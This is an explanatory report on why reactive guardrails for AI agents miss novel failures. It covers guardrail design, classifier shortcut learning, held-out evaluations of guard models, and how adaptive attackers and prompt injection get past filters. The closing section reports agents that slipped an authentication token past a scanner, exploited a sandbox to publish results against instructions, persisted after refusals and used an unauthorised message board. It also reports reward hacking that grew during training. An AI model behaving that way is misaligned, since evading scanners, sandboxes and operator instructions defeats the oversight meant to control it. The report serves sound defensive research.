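# Limits of reactive guardrails for AI agents against novel failures

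## What guardrails for AI agents are, and what makes one reactive

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by repeatedly choosing actions and reading their results. Each action calls a tool, for example to run a command, send a message or make a payment. These calls change files, accounts and machines, sometimes irreversibly, so developers add guardrails. A guardrail is a component outside the agent's reasoning that allows, blocks or escalates an input, an output or an action.

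A guardrail is reactive when its criteria come from known failures or attacks, whether a person wrote them as rules or a model learned them from examples. It is vulnerable to novel failures, meaning harmful inputs or behaviours that no rule covers and no training example resembles closely enough for the guardrail to recognise them.

### The agent loop

OpenAI's developer documentation page *Guardrails and human review* includes example code for a support agent that can cancel a shop's orders. When a customer asks the agent to cancel order 123, the model proposes calling the tool `cancel_order` with 123 as its argument. Ordinary software then runs the tool, which returns a line of text confirming the cancellation. That text becomes part of the model's input for the next step, when the model either calls another tool or writes a closing reply.

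Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, describe the same loop in symbols. At step *t* the model starts from a history *H*, which contains the task and everything that has happened since. It generates a plan *p* and an action *a*, which consists of a tool and its arguments. Running the action produces an observation *o*, and the triple (*p*, *a*, *o*) is appended to the history before the next step. The sequence of actions and observations on a task is the agent's trajectory.

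The last chance to stop the action *a* comes before it takes effect and the agent receives the observation *o*. The observation enters the same history as the user's instructions, so an attacker who plants instructions in a web page or an email can redirect the agent once it reads them. This is known as prompt injection.

### What a guardrail computes, and where it sits

In its simplest form a guardrail for actions is a function from context and proposed action to a verdict:

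*g*(context, proposed action) → allow, block or ask

Guardrails differ in the verdicts they use. Chen, Hu and Wang (2026), in *SAFETY SENTRY*, use execute, ask and refuse. They argue that a safe-or-unsafe label is too coarse because many actions are acceptable to one user but not to another, so their guard's context includes the user's preferences along with the task, the application and the earlier steps. Instead of asking a person, Sun and colleagues use a verdict called update, which sends the agent written feedback so that it can revise its plan and keep the harmless part of the task. The guardrails in *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) similarly return a message about plain mistakes, such as a missing required parameter.

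Developers can place a guardrail at the input, the output or the action. In the shop, an input guardrail might turn away a request for help with algebra homework, an output guardrail might remove another customer's address from a reply, and an action guardrail might compare the order number with the customer's account. Only the action guardrail examines the step that alters the order. Usage of these terms varies. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, counts tool results and stored memory as inputs and tool calls as outputs.

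Guardrails also leave gaps because of where they run. In OpenAI's toolkit, input guardrails run only for the first agent in a chain, and output guardrails run only for the agent that produces the final answer. Tool guardrails cover only the tools a developer has attached them to. A developer can also save time by running an input check in parallel with the main model, but work may then begin before the check finishes.

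### How developers make guardrails

*SoK* (2025) surveys guardrails against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. It divides the guardrails by method into rule-based, model-based and LLM-based. For agents, these correspond to hand-written rules, trained classifiers and prompted models.

A hand-written rule is ordinary code. For example, OpenAI's sample code for its toolkit includes a rule called `block_secrets`, which inspects the arguments of a tool call. A trained classifier is a model that has learned from labelled examples to sort text or actions into harmful and harmless. Llama Guard, a widely used classifier from Meta, labels prompts and responses this way. *AgentTrust* (2026) points out that such a classifier moderates content, so the label it gives a command that erases a whole disk depends on the surrounding text and not on the fact that the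 deletion is irreversible.

A prompted model is a general language model instructed to act as the judge. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) chose this method for deciding whether a request falls within an agent's intended function, after comparing it with alternatives. Matching requests against stored examples worked poorly when a request's meaning was unfamiliar, and a fine-tuned classifier did well on agents represented in its training data. Some products combine the methods. According to *HASTE* (2026), LlamaFirewall includes a trained detector for jailbreaks and prompt injections, an audit of the agent's reasoning, and a scanner for dangerous code.

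Whether a guardrail is reactive depends on more than its method. A hand-written rule can list the commands used in a past incident, or it can require approval for every payment. A prompted model can also be given either a catalogue of known attacks or a description of what the agent is for.

### Two meanings of "reactive"

Researchers use "reactive" in two senses, and confusing them makes some remedies look stronger than they are. The first concerns where a guardrail's criteria come from. *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense* (2025) uses this sense when it describes current defences as static guardrails and patches that struggle against attackers who adapt. The second concerns timing. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) applies the word to monitors that detect a violation only when it is imminent or has already happened.

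One example is a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. A monitor that is reactive in the timing sense raises the alarm when the ten minutes are up. ProbGuard instead uses records of earlier runs to estimate the probability that the robot will stay within the rule, and it intervenes when that probability drops below a threshold. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) extends the timing sense to include guardrails that check actions before execution, if they judge only the current action and do not model how risk builds up over a trajectory.

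A guardrail can be reactive in one of these senses but not the other. *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) describes an incident-response system with both an early check and a late one. After each tool call, the system tests conditions that a developer has written, such as whether a sensitive file is now in an unprotected directory. If so, the agent removes the copy and the system writes a new rule based on the incident. In the paper's example, the new rule blocks any plan to copy files from system directories into users' folders. This rule runs before the tool does, but its content comes entirely from one past failure.

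| | Decides before the action runs | Decides after the action has run |
|---|---|---|
| **Criteria from known failures** | The rule that the system of Xiao and colleagues writes after an incident, blocking similar plans | The guard in *PROACT-Agent*, built on labelled trajectories, which reads each tool result before the model's next step |
| **Criteria from a stated requirement** | The approval that OpenAI's sample code demands for every order cancellation | The developer's condition in the system of Xiao and colleagues: no sensitive file in an unprotected directory |

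In this report, "reactive" always refers to where the criteria come from, so both cells of the upper row count as reactive. The derived rule in the upper left cell is about copying between directories, so it misses an agent that emails the sensitive file or pastes its contents into a chat, even though the developer's original condition was aimed at exposure. Xiao and colleagues report success rates above 90% at preventing recurrence, which is the purpose of such a rule.

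A late check can still be useful. The guard in *PROACT-Agent* (2026) cannot undo a tool call that has already returned a result, but in a prompt injection the planted instruction often arrives in that result, and the harmful action comes a step later. On AgentDojo, a test environment for such attacks, the guard cut the success rate of targeted attacks from 20.82% to 0.40%, excluding denial-of-service attacks.

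Known failures and stated requirements are harder to separate in practice than in the table, because people write requirements partly from experience. Someone who has never seen a file leak may not think to forbid one. The two rows differ in whether the criterion describes the failure that occurred or the outcome its author wants to rule out.

### Degrees of novelty

Some novel failures differ much more than others from what a guardrail's makers had in mind. The least novel are new instances of a known kind. For example, a filter trained on English prompt injections may receive one in Portuguese, or one that makes the same request more politely. An exact-match rule misses it, but a good classifier may well catch it, so whether it counts as novel depends on the guardrail.

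A more novel failure is one of a new kind that still breaks a known principle. Lin and colleagues describe an agent that finds an internal file, moves it into a workspace folder and later creates a public sharing link. Each operation is routine, and a list of forbidden commands would contain none of them. The principle that confidential material must stay inside the organisation still covers the result, if somebody has written that principle down and the guardrail can apply it to a sequence of steps.

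The most distant kind of failure is one that nobody has described and for which no example or principle exists. We can illustrate such failures only in hindsight. Prompt injection was once one of them. Before developers connected language models to web pages and inboxes, a security team had little reason to check an email for instructions addressed to the software reading it.

Evidence about one degree does not carry over to the next. Dai and Wang (2026), in *AgentGuard*, took 461 recorded failures of coding agents and condensed them into 15 conditional rules, such as not weakening a failing test unless the task calls for it. On 100 tasks that had played no part in writing the rules, the share of abnormal executions fell from 69.0% to 26.7%, and successful completion rose from 21.7% to 35.0%. This is a substantial gain from purely retrospective criteria. The new tasks, however, came from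 the same collection as the old ones and contained the same sorts of planted difficulty: unsafe requests, missing files or commands, and ambiguous instructions. They test new instances of known kinds. (The rules also work as extra instructions to the agent and do not intercept its actions, so they are guardrails only in a loose sense.)

### Where novel failures come from

One source of novel failures is attackers who adapt. If a filter blocks one phrasing, they can try others until one passes, and repeat the process after every update. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) attributes this weakness to safety instructions that stay fixed after deployment and to classifiers trained on limited data, both of which help against known threats but handle new techniques poorly.

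The other source is the agent itself, even without an attacker. When a guardrail blocks one route to a goal, the task is still unfinished, so the model generates another route, which may be just as unsafe and not on any list. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in their systematic review *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, cite an experiment with agents that handled customer transactions. Even when 94% of unsafe actions were blocked, fewer than 5% of tasks were both safe and correct in most settings, because the agents found other unsafe routes. The reviewers caution that the finding comes from a single study and needs replication.

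The distinction affects which remedies work. Keeping a filter's details secret may slow an attacker, but it does not stop an agent from taking a harmful action during its ordinary work.

### False negatives and false positives

A guardrail's false negative rate is the share of harmful cases that it lets through, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it blocks. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful. The guardrail stops 90 of the harmful actions and lets 10 through, a false negative rate of 10%. It also blocks 198 of the 9,900 harmless ones, a false positive rate of 2%. Even at this low rate, 198 of the 288 blocked actions, or more than two thirds, are harmless, because harmless actions are so much more common.

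An average miss rate can also hide differences between kinds of harmful action. Suppose 95 of the 100 harmful actions were of known kinds and the guardrail missed 6 of them, while it missed 4 of the 5 novel ones. The overall miss rate is still 10%, but it is about 6% for known kinds and 80% for novel ones. Testers who drew all their harmful cases from past attacks would find the 6% rate but not the 80% rate. Sun and colleagues found that even on a published set of prompt injections, representative guardrails detected only 58.57% on average, a false negative rate of about 41%.

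Many guardrails produce a score, and a threshold turns the score into a verdict. Moving the threshold trades one error for the other. Chen and colleagues make this explicit for the choice between executing and asking. Their guard assigns probabilities *p*(execute) and *p*(ask), and unless refusal is the most probable verdict it executes only if

*p*(execute) / (*p*(execute) + *p*(ask)) ≥ τ

Raising the threshold τ sends more actions to a person, so the guard executes fewer actions it should have asked about but asks more often about actions that needed no question. Other models in the comparison made one of these errors far more often than the other. DeepSeek-V3, for example, asked needlessly in only 3.70% of the cases where it should have gone ahead, but went ahead in more than 57% of the cases where it should have asked. A threshold helps only if the score carries some information about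 the case. If a novel attack scores as low as ordinary traffic, any setting strict enough to stop the attack also stops the ordinary traffic.

### Deny lists, allow lists and fail-safe defaults

Every guardrail also needs a default for cases its criteria do not cover. A deny list names forbidden actions and permits the rest, while an allow list permits only the actions it names. For the shop's agent, a deny list might name commands that delete the customer database. An allow list might name the tools for looking up an order, cancelling an order and sending a reply, and the agent could then call no others.

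*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) gives the classic argument for the allow list. Among its eight design principles for secure systems is "fail-safe defaults", which it credits to E. Glaser in 1965 and which tells designers to "base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion" (reprinted in Levchenko, 2017, *Principles*). The argument is that an omission from an allow list makes the system refuse a legitimate request, which somebody soon notices, whereas an omission from a deny list makes it grant access it should have refused, which normal use may never reveal.

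A classifier trained to recognise harm works much like a deny list that also catches similar cases, because it allows anything that doesn't resemble a harmful example. Reactive guardrails therefore tend to fail by letting harmful actions through, which is the kind of failure Saltzer and Schroeder warned about. The principle of blocking by default also applies when the check itself breaks down. For cybersecurity work, OpenAI advises developers to block the action if the review times out.

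Whoever writes an allow list still needs foresight. They have to anticipate legitimate needs instead of attacks, and an agent is useful largely because it can handle requests that nobody planned for. An agent can also misuse a tool it is allowed to use. For example, an agent with access to `cancel_order` can cancel the wrong order.

Refusal is not always harmless. Massacci argues in *Is ‘deny access’ a valid ‘fail-safe default’ principle for building security* that in cars, aircraft and other connected machines, denying access may no longer be enough as a rule for safe design. For example, if a household robot's guardrail blocks every command it does not recognise, including one to switch off the stove, it could cause a fire.

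## Why filters trained on known attacks miss new ones

A trained classifier can catch an attack it has never seen only if the attack resembles the training examples in the features the classifier has learned to use. Those features can include the format of the text, its topic, or quirks of the dataset it came from, which may have little to do with what makes a prompt an attack.

### What a classifier learns from labelled prompts

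To train a classifier, developers collect prompts, label each one malicious or harmless, and convert it into numbers. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, took the numbers from inside a language model. As a model reads text, it computes long lists of internal values called activations. Fomin recorded the list *h* at the end of each user message, which for the model Llama-3.1-8B contains 4,096 numbers, and fitted a logistic regression:

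*p*(malicious) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*·*h* + *b*))

The term *w*·*h* is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by a weight, and *b* is a constant. Training adjusts the weights and the constant until malicious prompts score close to 1 and harmless ones close to 0. Many published guards are instead built by fine-tuning a whole language model. This changes far more weights, but the guard is still trained to reproduce the labels.

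The labels show which prompts are malicious but not why, so a classifier can learn to rely on any feature that tends to accompany a label, even one unrelated to attacks. Researchers call this shortcut learning, and the usual way of assembling training data encourages it. Fomin combined 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 samples, 47% of them malicious, and merged two that were almost identical in design, leaving 17. Six of these contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so a classifier could label every prompt in those 11 correctly just by recognising which dataset it came from.

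One of the harmless datasets is 10,000 emails from the energy company Enron, so a classifier trained on it may treat email formatting as evidence that a text is harmless. That would be a serious flaw in a guardrail for an agent that reads email, because attacks would arrive in the same format.

### Testing on a dataset the classifier has never seen

Ordinary cross-validation does not expose this problem. In five-fold cross-validation, a researcher shuffles the samples, splits them into five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been the test set. Although the test samples are new to the classifier, it was trained on thousands of others from the same datasets, so its shortcuts still work.

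Leave-one-dataset-out testing takes that advantage away:

1. Set one dataset aside, such as the Enron emails.
2. Train a new classifier on the other 16.
3. Use it to score every prompt in the dataset that was set aside.
4. Repeat for each of the 17 datasets and evaluate all the scores together.

Fomin reports the results as AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen malicious prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so it does not depend on a threshold. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. With activations from Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC was 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.912 in leave-one-dataset-out testing. The classifier therefore misranked about one pair in 250 in the first test and about one in 11 in the second. The gaps were similar or larger for the other three models he tested in full.

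| Model supplying the activations | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, dataset held out | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

Part of the drop may come from inconsistent scales rather than a failure to recognise attacks, because the last step compares scores from 17 separately trained classifiers. But several harmless datasets were easy in both tests, which lowers the average gap. When Fomin looked only at five datasets that mix malicious and harmless prompts, the gap was 12.5 points.

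The loss also varies widely between datasets. On one mixed collection, accuracy fell from 94.5% on its official test split to 69.1% when the whole dataset was held out, while on another it fell only from 97.9% to 96.7%. On InjecAgent, a set of prompt injections placed in tool results, the Llama-based classifier caught 98.9% of the attacks without having trained on the set, while the classifier built on the smallest Qwen model caught none. Both had scored above 0.99 in cross-validation, so a developer who saw only those scores would have had no reason to expect the Qwen classifier to fail.

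Fomin also held out whole categories of prompts from training, which is closer to testing on a new kind of attack than holding out a single dataset is. The openly harmful requests came from two datasets. Classifiers caught 71.1% of these requests when the other dataset stayed in training, but only 44.6% when both were held out. For jailbreaks and prompt injections, removing the rest of the category from training changed the result by one point or less.

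### Dataset shortcuts and attempts to remove them

To find out what the classifiers relied on, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activations as a much longer list of features. Only a few features are active at a time, and ideally each corresponds to one recognisable concept. He then checked how far the classifier's weight for each feature depended on any single dataset. If *w*ⱼ is the weight of feature *j* with all the data, and *w*ⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ is its weight with dataset *i* removed, the feature's retention is

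*r*ⱼ = minᵢ (*w*ⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / *w*ⱼ)

A value near 1 means the feature matters about equally whichever dataset is missing. One feature that had seemed to separate malicious from harmless prompts well kept only 3% of its weight when a particular dataset was missing.

Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. By that standard, 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features were shortcuts for Llama (28%) and 22 of 50 for Gemma (44%). The share depends on the choice of cutoff, ranging from 14% to 56% as the cutoff moves from 0.3 to 0.7. In a separate test that doesn't use the cutoff, a classifier trained to guess which dataset a prompt came from was right 96.6% of the time.

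The evidence does not establish that shortcuts cause the gap, and Fomin does not claim that they do. When he deleted the 14 shortcut features, the AUC changed by only 0.1 points, because other features carried much the same information.

Fomin also tried seven standard remedies, including reweighting the datasets and training the classifier to hide which dataset a prompt came from. Their effects on accuracy ranged from a loss of 1.75 points to a gain of 0.7, so none came close to closing the gap. The worst result came from removing the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset. This raised accuracy by 21.4 points on one set of email attacks but lowered it by 34.4 on InjecAgent. Removing 16 random directions changed almost nothing. The information that identifies a dataset seems to overlap with the information that identifies an attack, which would explain why it is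 hard to remove one and keep the other.

### Published guard models on new prompts

Fomin trained his own classifiers, so he knew exactly what was in their training data, but developers who download a finished guard model usually don't. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten such models on 1,445 prompts, 1,300 from public datasets and 145 written for the study. All nine models for which he lists results on both sets did worse on the new prompts. Six of them are shown here.

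| Guard model | Accuracy on public prompts | Accuracy on new prompts | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 57.2 |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 45.6 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 37.9 |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 26.2 |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 9.9 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 6.5 |

Qwen3Guard-8B, the best of the nine guards on public prompts, came fifth on the new ones. However, scores on the two sets are not directly comparable, because about 500 of the public prompts were harmless, compared with only 10 of the new ones. A guard that allowed every prompt would score about 38% on the public set and 7% on the new one, a drop of more than 31 points unrelated to novelty.

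Young's totals allow a fairer comparison. They imply that Qwen3Guard-8B caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts and between 29% and 36% of the harmful new ones, depending on how many of the ten harmless prompts it classified correctly. Its detection rate therefore did collapse on this test. By the same calculation, Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B caught about half of the harmful prompts in both sets. Its small drop on new prompts is poor evidence of robustness, because it already missed about half of the public ones.

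The sample also has only 145 prompts, so the margin of error is about eight points either way, and a single author wrote them with an eye to what might get past a guard. Many of the public prompts state their harmful purpose openly and the new ones generally do not, so a guard could miss the new ones because they are subtle rather than because they are new. The study shows that a guard can score high on public prompts and very low on other harmful ones, but it does not show how much of the difference comes from novelty.

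Young also found that two of the guards sometimes answered the request as an ordinary assistant would, instead of classifying it. Nemotron-Safety-8B did this in 13.6% of its responses and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B in 11.1%. A developer who expects only the verdicts "safe" and "unsafe" might have no rule for handling such answers.

### Benchmarks that overlap with the training data

Such drops may come from benchmark contamination, where the training data included test prompts or close copies of them. The guard then reproduces a memorised answer instead of recognising an attack. Young suspects contamination but says he cannot prove it, because a difference in style or ability could produce the same gap.

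*GuardNet* (Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues, 2026) provides what looks like a clearer case. The researchers tested ProtectAI-v2, a widely used prompt-injection detector, and measured its F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision (the share of flagged prompts that are harmful) with recall (the share of harmful prompts that are flagged). The detector scored 1.000 on 50 prompts that partly overlapped with public data, but 0.000 on 200 prompts from the benchmark JBB-Behaviors, which the researchers treat as unseen. They interpret the contrast as evidence of memorisation.

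A simpler explanation is that the harmful half of JBB-Behaviors consists of plain harmful requests, not prompt injections, so a detector built for injections has no particular reason to flag them. Fomin likewise found that this detector flagged none of the plain harmful requests in his datasets, although it caught 73.6% of jailbreaks. It is also doubtful that the benchmark was unseen, since Young counts the same material among his public prompts. The comparison is small and comes from a company that built one of the competing detectors. It is better evidence of a change of task than of contamination.

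Developers who know their own training data can directly measure how much of a test set overlaps with it. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) reports this overlap for a small guard trained on Russian and English. The guard missed 4 of 4,417 Russian prompt injections, a recall of 0.999, but at least 27.1% of that test set overlapped with the training data. On English translations of the same items, recall was 0.88. The difference can't be attributed to overlap alone, because the guard had less training in English and the team searched for copies only within each language. Still, the audit helps readers judge how much to trust the 0.999, and most published scores come without that information.

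The team also reserved a set of 156 Russian dialogues before development began and used it once, on the finished guard. Every request was an attack, and the guard missed 9.0% of them, close to the 11.4% it missed on the main development set. But it also flagged 40 of 71 harmless replies, a false positive rate of 56.3%, compared with 4.3% on the development set. Oblakov and colleagues suggest that the replies' unusual style may be responsible. The sample is small, but even the lower end of the confidence interval is 44.8%. A guard can therefore keep its miss rate on new data and still produce enough false positives to become hard to use.

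### New subjects and new formats

When a detector does worse on a new dataset, several things have changed at once. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) separates some of these changes by testing prompt-injection detectors on different subjects and formats. Shire and Kim trained three detectors themselves, and all three did well on held-out data similar to their training data. The best, a fine-tuned version of a small language model called DeBERTa, reached an F1 of 0.988.

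The detectors failed in different ways when the subject changed. One based on DistilBERT, another small language model, caught over 99% of attacks written in the vocabulary of medicine, law or finance, but only 43.5% of those written for a programming context, though this last figure varied considerably between training runs. A simpler detector that counted words and word pairs caught 91.6% of the programming attacks, but it also blocked 25.2% of harmless legal texts, compared with about 1% or less in the other three fields. An average over all four fields hides both the missed programming attacks and the blocked legal texts.

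Shire and Kim also collected 1,472 harmless prompts that discuss security or resemble instructions. The DeBERTa detector blocked 38% of them overall and 31% of those taken from public collections. When the researchers reformatted a sample of these prompts, for example by wrapping the text in JSON, the detector blocked 81%. Software tools often return their results in JSON, and agents read tool results constantly, so such a detector could interrupt much legitimate work. The prompts were chosen to be difficult, though, and the rates do not predict how often a detector would block ordinary traffic.

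Even a plain list of keywords and text patterns showed the same weakness, catching just 3.5% of attacks in the ordinary test but flagging 22.9% of the harmless security-related prompts. People who discuss attacks use the same words as attackers, so a filter that relies on vocabulary cannot tell them apart.

Shire and Kim then tried the obvious fix of adding harmless look-alikes to the training data. This almost eliminated over-blocking on test prompts they had written in the same way, but much of it remained on prompts from public collections, even after they added more look-alikes. The detectors had learned only from the kinds of examples Shire and Kim thought of, which differed from what real users wrote.

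### Confident errors

The detectors in these studies often give unfamiliar prompts extreme scores, so a guardrail that sent only middling scores to a person for review would miss many of them. In one training run, the DeBERTa detector scored 62.8% of the harmless security-related prompts at 0.1 or below and 32.1% at 0.9 or above, leaving about 5% in between. Shire and Kim tried every threshold and found none that kept F1 at 0.95 while blocking no more than 10% of the harmless prompts from public collections. The lowest average blocking rate among their three detectors was 22.6%.

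*Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) tested how often three published detectors miss attacks. Biswas set each detector's threshold to block 1% of the harmless prompts in a standard dataset, then kept the thresholds fixed while changing the type of attack. False negative rates ranged from 1% to 97%. Where there were enough missed attacks to judge, the detectors' average confidence (1 − *p*) that those attacks were harmless stayed between 0.99 and 1.00.

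This result follows partly from the method. The thresholds lay between 0.004 and 0.028, so any attack that got through must have scored below 0.028, which puts 1 − *p* above 0.97. Better evidence, which does not depend on the thresholds, comes from Meta's Prompt-Guard-2 detector. It gave one group of prompt injections in documents an average attack probability of about 0.09, and another group about 0.003.

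Calibration error, the usual quality check, would not have revealed this. It measures how far predicted probabilities differ from observed frequencies. For the first group, tested together with harmless documents, it was only 0.062, because 778 of the 838 texts were harmless and the detector gave most of them low scores. When Biswas computed the error for the attacks alone, it was 0.907.

The attacks that the two larger detectors missed were about as effective as those they caught. Against two small language models, between 38% and 44% of the missed attacks succeeded, compared with 37% to 46% of the caught ones.

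A filter can miss attacks because it can't distinguish them from harmless text or because its threshold is too high. On the hardest group of injections, ProtectAI-v2 had an AUC of 0.42, slightly worse than random, so moving its threshold would not have helped. A general model that Biswas prompted to act as a judge missed 80.5% of the same group, but its AUC was 0.909. It ranked most attacks above most harmless texts but scored them below the fixed threshold. A lower threshold would have caught many more of them, but to choose it well, a developer needs examples of the new attacks, which aren't available yet.

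### Larger models and reasoning

Evidence is mixed on whether larger models are better at recognising what an attack is trying to do and depend less on surface features. In Fomin's tests, the gap was about half as large for the 8-billion-parameter model as for the 2-billion one, but it shrank little further at 27 billion. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model reached a held-out AUC of 0.910, practically the same as the 8-billion version. In Biswas's comparison of two sizes of Prompt-Guard-2, the larger model missed 21.7% of one group of injections, while the smaller missed 90.0%. On a harder group, the larger model still missed 69.3%.

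Young found that the smaller guard in one model family did better on new prompts. LlamaGuard-3-1B was right on 51.0% of them, and the 8-billion-parameter version on only 24.8%. But the smaller model was also much stricter, getting about 36% of harmless prompts wrong compared with under 3% for the larger one. Strictness raises accuracy on a test set where 93% of the prompts are harmful, so the result is weak evidence that smaller guards generalise better.

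In September 2026 Oblakov and colleagues published a comparison of 35 guards, including several sizes of the same models. Qwen3Guard caught 73% of the English prompt injections at 0.6 billion parameters and 83% at both 4 and 8 billion. YuFeng-XGuard-Reason, a family designed to reason about risk, caught 87% at 0.6 billion parameters and 90% at 8 billion. However, the 8-billion version of YuFeng-XGuard-Reason missed 43% of harmful Russian replies, while Qwen3Guard's missed 26%.

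It is unclear whether reasoning explains the better scores. The two families had different training data, and the larger YuFeng guard returned its verdict in about 72 milliseconds, less than half the time the equivalent Qwen3Guard took, which leaves little time for lengthy reasoning first. In a more direct test, Fomin asked an 8-billion-parameter model to reason step by step before judging a prompt. Its answers to malicious prompts were cut off before they reached a verdict, so the test gave no usable result.

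The instructions given to a judge can matter as much as its size. With four different wordings, the same 8-billion-parameter model caught between 11% and 93% of prompt injections, and its false positive rate rose from 1.4% with the wording that caught the fewest to 18.9% with the one that caught the most. General models of similar size also differ widely. In the JBB-Behaviors test by Neves and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B caught 91% of harmful requests and wrongly flagged 8% of harmless ones, while Qwen2.5-7B caught 28% of harmful requests.

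A medium-sized guard often does better than a very small one, but none of these studies shows that further size or reasoning closes the gap. The studies do not test the most capable general models as guards, and the comparisons of published guards cannot establish which test attacks were absent from every guard's training data.

### Why an adaptive attacker is worse than ordinary change

In ordinary distribution shift, the data change for reasons unrelated to the filter. A company might start serving customers in another country, or its agent might begin to read legal contracts. The filter misses some of the new inputs by accident, and the average miss rate describes the damage reasonably well.

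An attacker looks for the blind spots on purpose. Suppose a filter misses a fraction *m* of attack attempts, and that attempts succeed or fail independently. The probability that at least one of *k* attempts gets through is

1 − (1 − *m*)^*k*

If a filter misses 10% of attacks, 20 attempts give an 88% chance of at least one success. If it misses 1%, 100 attempts give a 63% chance. These figures assume that attempts are independent, which real attempts are not. The figures overstate the chance of success when the attempts all resemble one another, because the filter may block every one. They understate it when the attacker learns from each refusal, which makes later attempts more likely to succeed.

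An attacker can also reuse a prompt that gets past the filter. If the filter always gives the same verdict on the same input, that prompt will keep passing until somebody updates the filter, and the attacker can share it with others. The average miss rate is then a poor measure of the risk, because the attacker can repeat a prompt that works instead of trying new ones. According to Fomin, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) used adaptive attacks to bypass twelve recent defences.

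Most of the miss rates in this section come from fixed sets of prompts. Fomin warns that a classifier with a small gap between his two tests may still be vulnerable to someone trying to evade it, and Shire and Kim explicitly assume an attacker who gets no feedback. Their figures estimate how often a filter fails when attackers don't adapt to it. For a determined attacker, a more relevant measure would be the number of attempts needed to find one prompt that passes, which neither study measures.

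## Agent failures that no attacker caused and no rule named

An agent that works on a task for hours can get past a guardrail much as a determined attacker would, by trying one route after another. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes this happening inside the company with an agent running on an unreleased general-purpose model that can work alone for very long periods. About two months earlier, OpenAI had announced that the model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a problem in geometry. During limited, monitored internal use, the model behaved in ways that OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had not captured.

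The failures came from sequences of permitted steps, from persistence after a refusal, and from conflicting or forgotten instructions, often in combination.

### Permitted steps that add up to a forbidden result

Many guardrails judge one action at a time, which leaves a blind spot that better criteria cannot remove. Suppose every action in a harmful trajectory also occurs in some harmless trajectory. A guardrail that looks only at the action has to give the same verdict in both places, so it can stop the harmful trajectory only by also interrupting harmless work. The agent described by Lin and colleagues, which moves an internal file and later shares it through a public link, fits this pattern.

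In OpenAI's own example, a model working on a problem found that other systems had submitted successful solutions that were private, and it tried to retrieve them from the evaluation's servers. A scanner blocked the attempt because it detected an authentication token, a string that works like a password. The model then got the token past the scanner. The model crossed the boundary around other systems' private work, and the scanner failed to stop it because it checked for tokens, not for what the agent was trying to obtain.

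OpenAI presents this as a case where each step can look acceptable while the sequence does not. But the model also wrote, both in its reasoning and in its comments to the user, that it was working around the scanner. A monitor that read those comments would have had direct evidence of the problem, without having to infer it from the actions.

### Persistence after a refusal

When earlier OpenAI models reached the limits of their sandbox, the isolated environment in which an agent's code runs, they stopped and returned to the user. The new model often kept trying. In one internal test it spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox so that it could publish a result on a public website. The sandbox had looked stronger than it was, partly because earlier models gave up on publishing before finding a weakness. An evaluation made for short tasks also misses this persistence because it ends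 before the behaviour begins.

OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 describes a separate incident at the company Hugging Face, involving agents that were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can exploit software flaws. No model had solved 198 of the tasks, or 22%, yet OpenAI found that these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an unauthorised message board. An unsolved task was therefore more than 40 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents were also more likely to use the board when OpenAI allowed them more reasoning.

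Training can strengthen this tendency. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for completing a task, which makes the behaviour that earned the reward more common. Some of OpenAI's training tasks were impossible to complete as intended because a file or tool was missing, but a model could still earn the reward by going out of bounds. OpenAI reviewed one training run that contributed to the main model in the incident and found that this out-of-bounds probing had increased as training went on.

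OpenAI says it had patched the vast majority of the reward hacks (unintended ways of earning a reward) it had observed. These patches are reactive because each removes a known shortcut. The model may still have learned to look for shortcuts.

### Conflicting and forgotten instructions

The result the long-horizon model published came from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public benchmark for training a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had instructed the model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. The model instead followed the benchmark's instructions, which are to submit results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. In doing so, it disobeyed OpenAI's instruction and got past the sandbox's block on external access.

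OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record submissions cite it.

The conflicting instruction reached the model in material it read during the task, as a prompt injection would. But nobody had planted it, and it was an ordinary request that most participants should follow, so there was no reason for a detector trained on attacks to flag it.

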